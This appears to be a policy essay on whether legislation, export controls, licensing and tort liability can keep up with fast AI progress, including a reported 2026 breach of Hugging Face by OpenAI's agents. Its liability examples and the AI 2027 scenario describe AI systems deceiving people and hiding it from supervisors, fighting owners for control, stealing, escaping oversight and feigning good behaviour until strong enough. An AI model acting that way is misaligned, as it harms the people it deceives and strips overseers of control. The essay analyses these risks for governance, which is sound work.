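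With fifteen years, the EU could go through its whole process almost three times. It could pass a law, find out what was wrong with it and pass a better one. A slow start would then matter much less than being able to correct mistakes.

Laws that take years to make can also help if transformative AI arrives soon, as long as work on them began early enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. Nobody could create that power in time if work began only shortly before transformative AI arrived in 2027. The EU has it because the Commission started work on the law in 2021, when few people expected general-purpose models to matter so soon.

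### What can a government do at once?

If transformative AI is less than three years away, governments will mostly have to rely on powers they already have. In the United States, these include the Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's reporting order. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* suggests using section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand information from companies, to compile a register of advanced chips in the country. Another provision lets the government keep a reserve of outside experts to call on. Officials could use these powers to find out who can train a dangerous model, but the powers alone would not stop anyone from training one. When Congress renewed the Act in 2018, it set most of these powers to expire in September 2025, so a president can use them only as long as Congress keeps extending them.

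Export controls proved stronger. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Amazon's chief executive had passed on a warning that users could get round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. By 30 June it had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller,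 2026).

The government therefore took a leading AI model off the market within hours, without new legislation, but the legal basis for doing so is shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

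Both grounds are weak. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A regulation about particular countries is also an odd basis for a rule that covers a Canadian in Toronto. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the order.

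Courts may defer to the department less than it would like. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the usual procedures for making rules and from the ordinary route for challenging them, which is a large part of why the department could move so fast.

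Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that a series of such orders can become a system of rules that nobody debated. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It told the press that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*).

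Other models have been held back without an order. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which the government can examine a model for up to a month before release. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was arguing for a federal statute, and a company that agrees to a request has not strictly been prevented from releasing its model, though after 12 June every developer knew that refusing might lead to an order.

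Export law has a more basic limit as a safety measure, because it controls who may use a model, not whether the model is safe. A company could comply and still train a far more dangerous successor, as long as only Americans worked on it. If the main risk comes from systems that a developer uses internally to speed up its research, blocking foreign customers does nothing to reduce it. The June letter locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, which might have accidentally slowed such research, but the department soon let them back in.

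### Could the United States license models or classify research?

A government that wanted firmer control could require developers to get a licence before they train or release a powerful model. It could also make dangerous AI research secret, as the United States did with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous AI, examine in *Governing AI R&D* whether American courts would accept either measure. They conclude that licensing is legally possible but slow, and that secrecy is much harder to defend.

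The first problem is freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend this protection to code that only machines read. The court later withdrew the ruling, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to exchange ideas.

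Research papers are speech, so a ban on publishing them would be a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, a district judge did bar *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on it. A secrecy law for AI would have to rest on this weak precedent, and its defenders could not point to an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

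Licensing is easier to justify because the government would be regulating what a product can do. If the rules restrict speech, they can still survive if they set clear criteria, require prompt decisions, allow access to a court and require the government to justify a refusal. Judges would apply stricter scrutiny to a test that targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon. Even then, the Supreme Court has accepted national security reasons without proof of an imminent attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government forbid an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more easily persuaded by the risk of bioweapons than by the risk of losing control of AI, which might seem too speculative.

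The larger obstacle to licensing is administrative law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance, so it could not base a licensing system on an old statute about something else. Congress would have to pass a law, and the agency would then have to propose detailed rules, take and answer comments, and defend the result in court. This could easily take longer than a three-year timeline allows. Congress could shorten the rulemaking by writing an exemption into the statute, as it did for export controls, but companies and citizens would lose some protection against bad decisions.

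These doctrines make early restrictions harder to justify than late ones, because the case for a restriction gets stronger as the danger becomes clearer and closer. In a slow takeoff, the evidence may build up while there is still time to use it, but in a fast one, evidence strong enough to persuade a judge might appear only weeks before the restriction stops being useful.

### What more time is good for

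Detailed rules become outdated over fifteen years. The threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, will miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve. The 2021 draft of the AI Act was out of date before the Act became law. A legislature with time would do better to invest in the means of making and changing rules, which Hadfield calls legal infrastructure. She makes three proposals.

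The first is a national register of frontier models. Before offering a model in the country, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, the data and computing power that went into it, the tests the developer ran and the risks it knows of. The model would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in 2023. New York's RAISE Act has since introduced a duty for large developers to register with the state.

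The second is a register of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 chairs from a supplier and never pays. The supplier needs to know whom to sue. Companies already file an address where anyone can deliver legal papers, and Hadfield would similarly link each agent to a responsible person or firm. The register will matter even more if legislators eventually allow agents to own property and be sued themselves.

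The third is a regulatory market. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators, which would compete to develop ways of testing for that outcome. Each developer would have to hire one and meet its requirements. A regulator that let dangerous models through would lose its licence and all its customers. Supporters hope competition would attract the money and technical talent that government agencies lack.

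One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that regulators have an incentive to be cheap, but that the threat of losing their licence limits how lax they can be. That threat works only if officials notice the laxity. Crashes expose lax regulation of car safety, but a private regulator could be careless about catastrophic risk for years without a catastrophe to reveal it. ARI is more cautious and would start with government examiners, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. It would bring in private verifiers gradually and have government keep some examinations permanently.

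A regulatory market suits long timelines because it needs a new industry as well as a new statute. A model register could be useful much sooner because it requires little beyond disclosure. However, its off-switch relies on customers to check that a model is registered, so, like export controls, it doesn't reach a developer that uses its own model internally.

Precedent is also more valuable if transformative AI is far off. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, notes that courts took decades to adapt accident law to railways and factories. They first made it harder to sue industrial firms, by requiring proof of carelessness, and much later made it easier to sue the makers of defective goods. With fifteen years, judges could try out a rule for AI agents, see its effects and revise it. Dafoe's case for training people is stronger too if they have time to learn from several generations of models and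 several bad rules.

More time also gives opponents more chances to undo a law. President Biden's order on AI lasted fifteen months before his successor revoked it, and Colorado's AI law did not last long enough to take full effect. If transformative AI is fifteen years away, an institution built for it will have to survive at least three more US presidential elections, so broad political support may matter more than a perfect design.

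### Will AI speed up the law?

If AI can do legal work, lawmaking might speed up as the technology does. Some evidence supports this. Thompson cites one study in which AI made people 12–32% faster at legal tasks, and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. In a 2026 survey of lawyers in 27 countries, 40% worked in offices that used AI, up from 22% a year earlier.

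He argues that cheaper lawyers will bring more disputes to trial, which gives judges more chances to change the law. Suppose a passenger claims $10,000 from the maker of a self-driving car. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, and the company thinks she has a 50% chance. If a trial costs each side $2,000, she expects to gain $7,000 − $2,000 = $5,000, and the company expects to lose $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000. Both would prefer a settlement between those amounts to a trial. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, she will not accept less than $6,500 and the company will not pay more than $5,500, so they go to court.

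The effect should be strongest in areas such as accident law, where the parties usually have no contract. In other areas, AI may help people write more complete contracts, which would prevent disputes and slow the law's development. Courts might also respond to the extra cases by raising their fees. In Thompson's example, accident law might adjust to self-driving cars in a decade or less if everything goes well, which is still far too slow if transformative AI arrives within three years.

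AI would speed up legislation less, because most of the time does not go into drafting. The AI Act took about 63 months from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models. If a quarter of this, about 16 months, was research and drafting (a generous estimate), and AI made that work 130% more productive, those 16 months would shrink to 7 and the total to 54. The rest of the time went to bargaining, voting and waiting periods that legislators chose to give companies. In New York, faster drafting would not have shortened the six months between the bill's passage and the governor's signature, or the further year before the signed law was to take effect.

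Cutting lawmaking from 63 months to 54 makes it about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic was that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. If both figures were right, AI would widen the gap between technology and law. Lobbyists and litigants will also have the same tools as legislators, and can use them to produce thousands of objections to a proposed rule. AI could help more by changing the bargaining itself, for instance by finding compromises that human negotiators miss, but nobody has shown that it can do this for a contested statute.

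Automated compliance looks more promising. Under Hadfield's scheme, a customer's software could check a model's registration with each request, so a suspension would take effect almost immediately. Under June's export order, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not identify foreign users at short notice. With identity checks already in place, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. Officials might find a power easier to use when it does less damage.

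But software can check only what somebody has defined precisely. It can check whether a registration is valid, but not whether a model makes a bioweapon more likely, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Automation can therefore shorten the time between a decision and its effect from months to seconds, but it does not help officials decide sooner. Engineers would also have to build the system before anyone needed it, so in a short scenario it would help only if work started now.

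## Does liability for harm still work when AI progress is fast?

If developers must pay for the harm they cause, lawmakers don't have to know in advance how to make AI safe, as they would to write detailed rules. Each developer has to work that out or pay for its mistakes. American courts can already order such payments under tort law, which covers most wrongs, other than broken contracts, that one private party can sue another over. Tort law applies to a new AI system from the day of its release, without any new statute. But in a fast takeoff, there may be little time between the first serious injury and one that no court can remedy.

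### Why would a developer take more care?

An AI company and its customers share the benefits of a risky product, but other people may suffer the harm. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a filter that cuts the chance of criminals using its model to attack hospitals from 1% to 0.5%, and that such an attack would do $500 million in damage. If the hospitals bear the loss, the developer has little reason to buy the filter. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the filter saves it an average of 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million, which is more than the filter costs.

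Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability for harm should be the main way of governing advanced AI. In a podcast interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor who used to campaign for carbon taxes, explained why he would not simply tax AI instead. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size, by contrast, can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and victims can often find out which system hurt them.

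How well liability works depends largely on what a victim has to prove. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting has been negligent, but a careful driver normally has not, even if the trip was unnecessary. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. American courts reserve this for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Liability for defective products lies in between. Someone injured by a badly designed product usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, even though lawyers often call this liability strict.

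Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. A victim who sues for negligence would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may not have been one. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent precautions, or to delay a model for six months until better tools for checking it exist.

### What if nobody can pay?

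Ordinary damages stop working once the harm exceeds what a company can pay, which happens long before a disaster kills everyone. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A company with $100 billion in insurance and assets would lose everything at 10,000 deaths, and it would lose no more if ten million people died.

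Weil would use punitive damages to charge for the catastrophe before it happens. Courts add these damages to compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would apply them to near misses, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. Suppose an AI running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it tricks 100 people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each participant, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

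If near misses are uncertain, the award has to be larger, because a developer that gets lucky pays nothing. For extinction the sums become enormous. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is

8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system first causes a near miss for which someone can sue. The award must then be $80 billion / 0.1 = $800 billion for the developer's expected liability before release to equal the full $80 billion.

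That award is 80 times the largest insurance policies Weil describes. A developer that could raise only $200 billion would go bankrupt and leave three-quarters of it unpaid. Its expected payment would be 10% × $200 billion = $20 billion, a quarter of the risk it imposes on everyone else. The shortfall grows with the danger. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, the award would have to be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, yet the developer would still expect to pay only $20 billion. At that level of risk, making the system safer saves the developer money only if it also makes near misses less likely. Liability would work better if near misses were more frequent. If the developer expected ten of them, each award could be $8 billion, which a single policy could cover, although the ten together would still cost $80 billion.

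Weil would also make developers carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer would want evidence of safety before selling a policy, and a developer that could not buy cover or raise enough money to insure itself could not release the system. A chief executive who thinks the risks are imaginary would therefore have to convince somebody more cautious. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the requirement works only if developers are liable for harm. A developer that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure. In the extinction example, though, no insurer could cover an $800 billion award, so requiring full cover would amount to a ban.

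Courts are unlikely to adopt all of this on their own. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, judges are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the actual harm, and no precedent bases an award on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to work. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that only a legislature can announce the rule before the first case. A court has to wait for someone to sue, and in a very fast takeoff the early cases would not finish in time. So although negligence law already exists, Weil's version of liability needs a new statute, which would face the usual legislative delays.

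### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler way to set the extra damages. His post *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk is low and help a lot if it is high. For every such disaster, he reasons, there are probably many near misses, so owners who have to pay heavily for near misses will also work to avoid the disaster. His formula is

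D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages owed and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers choose M, which is above 0, and F, which is above 1. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
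- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owners.

In the drug trial, the AI acted as an agent and deceived people. If its wide range of abilities also contributed, N is 3. With M at $10 million and F at 3, the damages are ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³ = $540 million. If the AI had also stolen money and fought its owners for control, N would be 5 and the damages would be $4.86 billion. Because M is added to the harm, the damages for a frightening incident are large even if it hardly hurts anyone.

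Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and several are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide how to treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". But under Hanson's version, the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, which some people put at one in a million and others above 10%. Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as juries don't consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

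Like Weil, Hanson would make liability strict and require insurance. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in foom, who could see the scheme "actually helping" if it applied worldwide, though that would be hard to achieve.

### Where is liability in a fast race?

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each company and government is acting in its own best interests. Many proposals that sound sensible in the abstract turn out to have problems when tested this way.

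One of the group's examples concerns liability and comes from *AI 2027*, its earlier narrative forecast. In 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is using a system called Agent-4 to make its AI research fifty times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it will probably lose its lead if it shuts the system down. The group suggests that liability may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it doesn't see how liability would settle this choice.

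Suppose Congress had made developers strictly liable in 2026 and had allowed punitive damages for near misses. OpenBrain would have a reason to test its early models for longer before selling them. But Agent-4 works only inside the company, and nobody can sue unless it injures an outsider. If engineers catch it lying to them, that is a serious warning but not an injury that would support a lawsuit. OpenBrain's directors then have to weigh possible damages against the prospect of losing to China. They may expect that by the time of any judgment they will either own the most powerful technology in history or be unable to pay. If Agent-4 escapes human control, there may be no court left to hear a claim. The statute would therefore improve the early releases but hardly affect the most dangerous decision, which is whether to keep using Agent-4.

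Liability might even make that decision worse. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For a company close to building superintelligence, the obvious gamble is to develop it faster.

Weil's partial reply is that developers respond to the damages they expect, so his scheme could in principle work without a court ever awarding any. A legislature could make insurance apply even earlier by requiring it for training as well as release. An insurer might then refuse to cover Agent-4 until it saw evidence of alignment, and OpenBrain would have to stop or break the law.

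This would help, but the rule against training without insurance is what stops OpenBrain. Officials would have to learn that Agent-4 exists, decide how much cover it needs and enforce the rule while a rival catches up. A licensing system would face the same difficulties. Insurers may not be ready either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes insurers moving away from AI coverage and compares this with the 2010s, when they grew nervous about cyberattacks because they could not assess the risk. They eventually helped make multi-factor authentication standard. A more hopeful post on the LawAI blog describes several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk, though its author works for one of them.

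Another reply is that *AI 2027* is the wrong scenario to consider. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about misuse will have a different scenario in mind. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills 500 people. At $10 million a life, the damages come to $5 billion, which a large developer could pay, and the courts would still be working. The prospect of such a case might persuade the developer to screen its users more carefully. Liability could also help in a takeoff that lasts for years, because insurers would have time to raise premiums for developers with bad records. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can cause limited, compensable harm before they can cause much worse harm.

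The group also accepts that liability might be worthwhile as part of a larger plan. To judge a modest measure like this, it suggests finding a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much one had to change the main story to reach it. It acknowledges that a detailed story can come to seem more likely than it is. The OpenBrain example is good evidence that liability does little in a secret race lasting months, but it is no evidence about how likely such a race is.

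### Should liability be strict?

Lawyers who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about strict liability. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because of what happens when a developer cannot pay. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously or in a more profitable way. Each release carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, if the developer chose the cautious release, a jury might find that it took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

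This is a serious problem for Weil because it arises with the disasters that worry him most. Punitive damages for near misses would restore some of the incentive, since after a smaller accident a jury could award more for the riskier release. But that works only while the developer can afford the awards.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law can cover the decision to release a system. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks courts could treat AI the same way. He would make cases easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as stealing. Negligence suits can also reveal a company's decisions. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed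 months of planned safety evaluation of one model into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

Another objection is that strict liability could discourage useful releases. A model that finds security flaws may help thousands of companies repair their software and a few criminals attack it. A strictly liable developer would pay for the damage from the attacks but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would rather reward such benefits with grants or prizes than excuse developers from paying for harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could add more to the insurance costs of the people it is supposed to protect than the extra safety is worth to them.

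Under either form of liability, a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for the people who sue it. This is especially worrying with AI because governments depend on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, since strict rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and no longer believed that liability could be the main strategy. Weil still believes it can, but he acknowledges in a post for LawAI that liability will not produce enough safety research, because that research also benefits companies that did not pay for it.

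The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, supports strict liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the institute's model bill, which would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Harms within any twelve-month period would be added together. The developer could not use the defence that the model had acted on its own, and it could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. If it released a model's weights, it would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

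The summary lists neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for near misses. At $10 million a life, damages would reach $1 billion for 100 deaths, and 10,000 deaths would use up the assets of a developer with $100 billion. The bill would therefore do most to discourage that developer from risking disasters that kill between 100 and 10,000 people. Existing law would cover an accident that killed three people but revealed a much larger danger. The bill would also add almost nothing to the developer's reasons to avoid causing human extinction.

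The bill also goes further than recent lawmaking. California's SB 53 does not focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### How fast is too fast?

Liability can deter a catastrophe if smaller accidents are likely to come first, courts will still have power over the developer afterwards, and the developer can pay. The amount a developer expects to pay is roughly

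chance of a near miss × chance that a court can collect × the award or everything the developer has, whichever is smaller

Consider again the system with an expected loss of $80 billion, and suppose its developer can raise $200 billion. Using invented probabilities, suppose a takeoff that lasts several years has a 50% chance of a near miss and a 95% chance that a court can collect. The award is $80 billion / 0.5 = $160 billion, which the developer can afford, so it expects to pay 0.5 × 0.95 × $160 billion = $76 billion. If the takeoff lasts several months, suppose those chances are 10% and 20%. The award is then $80 billion / 0.1 = $800 billion, but the developer can pay only $200 billion, so it expects to pay 0.1 × 0.2 × $200 billion = $4 billion. If releasing the system now is worth $30 billion more than waiting until it is safe, liability would make a self-interested developer wait in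 the slow case but not in the fast one.

Lawsuits can continue after superintelligence arrives, so a developer may still be held liable for accidents during a fast takeoff if the takeoff goes well and courts keep their authority. Liability stops deterring a developer that expects to become too powerful to sue, or expects a government to take over its work and protect it.

The chance of a near miss is especially hard to estimate. A misaligned system might behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. Developers might also train away the visible misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits without removing its cause. Weil acknowledges this danger and concedes that liability is unlikely to be enough if developers expect few warnings. Compulsory insurance would not fully solve this problem, because an insurer pays only when someone can bring a claim. An insurer that expects no near misses, and no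 working courts after a catastrophe, can sell cheap cover to a very dangerous company.

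## Do early accidents bring about law before it is too late?

Accidents can lead to legislation as well as lawsuits. Much of the optimism about a slow takeoff is based on the expectation that an AI system will do visible damage that society survives, voters will demand action, and a legislature will pass a law that takes effect before the decisive period begins. People who work on AI risk call such an accident a "warning shot".

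For an early accident to bring about law in time, it has to happen while people can still contain the AI that caused it, somebody has to disclose it, officials and voters have to understand what went wrong, and enough time has to remain for a law to take effect. Even if each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

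An early public display of misalignment looks more likely than it used to. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that everything would seem fine until it was too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption has weakened, partly because models turned out to have very uneven abilities. A model may be able to break into a company's network but unable to avoid getting caught.

Disclosure of an accident often depends on a company that would rather keep it quiet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do about their products. The report explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. But an AI developer also knows more about its product than any regulator does, and it may learn of an accident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

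### How quickly has law followed accidents in other fields?

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the medicine, and officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

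That speed is a little misleading, because a bill to reform drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and the deaths got it moving. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, the campaigner Elmore (2025) criticises people on her own side who simply hope an AI accident will win the argument for them. "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone," she writes, and the drug law fits her point.

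The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 led quickly to a treaty on reporting accidents, but only slowly to one on running reactors safely. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. By October 1986, a convention was in force that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not come into force until October 1996, and even that relies on governments to review each other's reports.

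Sometimes an accident leads to hardly any law. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Biosecurity experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, and researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused COVID-19. Even a small chance that it did seems a good reason to restrict the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 they continued largely unrestricted around the world. By then, more than five years after the pandemic started, the United States had begun to withdraw public funding. The dispute over the cause also made the subject more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to pass.

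| Accident | Law | Months from accident to binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous medicine, 1937 | Proof of safety before a new drug goes on sale | 8 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Duty to report nuclear accidents to other states | 6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Duties on the safety of nuclear power plants | 126 |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | Worldwide limits on gain-of-function research | None after more than five years |

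These four examples suggest that law follows an accident quickly when a draft already exists or when the rule requires little of the people who have to agree to it. A treaty that limited how countries develop AI would require a great deal of them. The examples were chosen for their variety, so they cannot show how often law follows an accident.

### What followed the July breach?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted about four and a half days and left a record of some 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agent as its own, according to a post by the software company Elcomsoft.

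Disclosure was quick only because the agents had broken into another company. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report the incident.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two interpretations of the breach. AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents became more capable, while cybersecurity specialists saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. These interpretations lead to different laws. Someone who blames negligence may be satisfied with a security standard, but someone who blames misalignment may want to stop developers from building more capable agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think both camps are partly right.

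Political will grew over the following weeks. Employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", at the end of July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In a November exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

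It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August people were far angrier about data centres, and that this anger later merged with fear of rogue agents. The exit poll covered AI and data centres together, so its results cannot separate the two.

The main responses by early December look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who can enforce it? |
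|---|---|---|
| August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Only the companies themselves |
| September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates several AI companies | The FTC, under existing consumer law |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Nobody |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody |
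| 15 October | A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, holds its first official meeting | It can advise, but it has made no rules |
| 3 December | The companies accept first deadlines under the Accord | Nobody |
| 4 December | Congress has several bills and drafts but has enacted none | Nobody yet |

The companies acted first by pausing some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. At the end of the month Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also reportedly shelved a model that it had planned to release in October. But by 19 November both companies had released newer models, including Anthropic's Fable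 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. The pauses did not last long enough for Congress to pass a law.

A company's promise to pause is also unreliable. Anthropic used to pledge that it would stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, five months before the breach, it changed that policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its fear of falling behind is understandable, but a pledge with that exception is least likely to hold in a close race, when it matters most, whereas a law could apply to the competitor as well.

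### Could the voluntary promises become binding?

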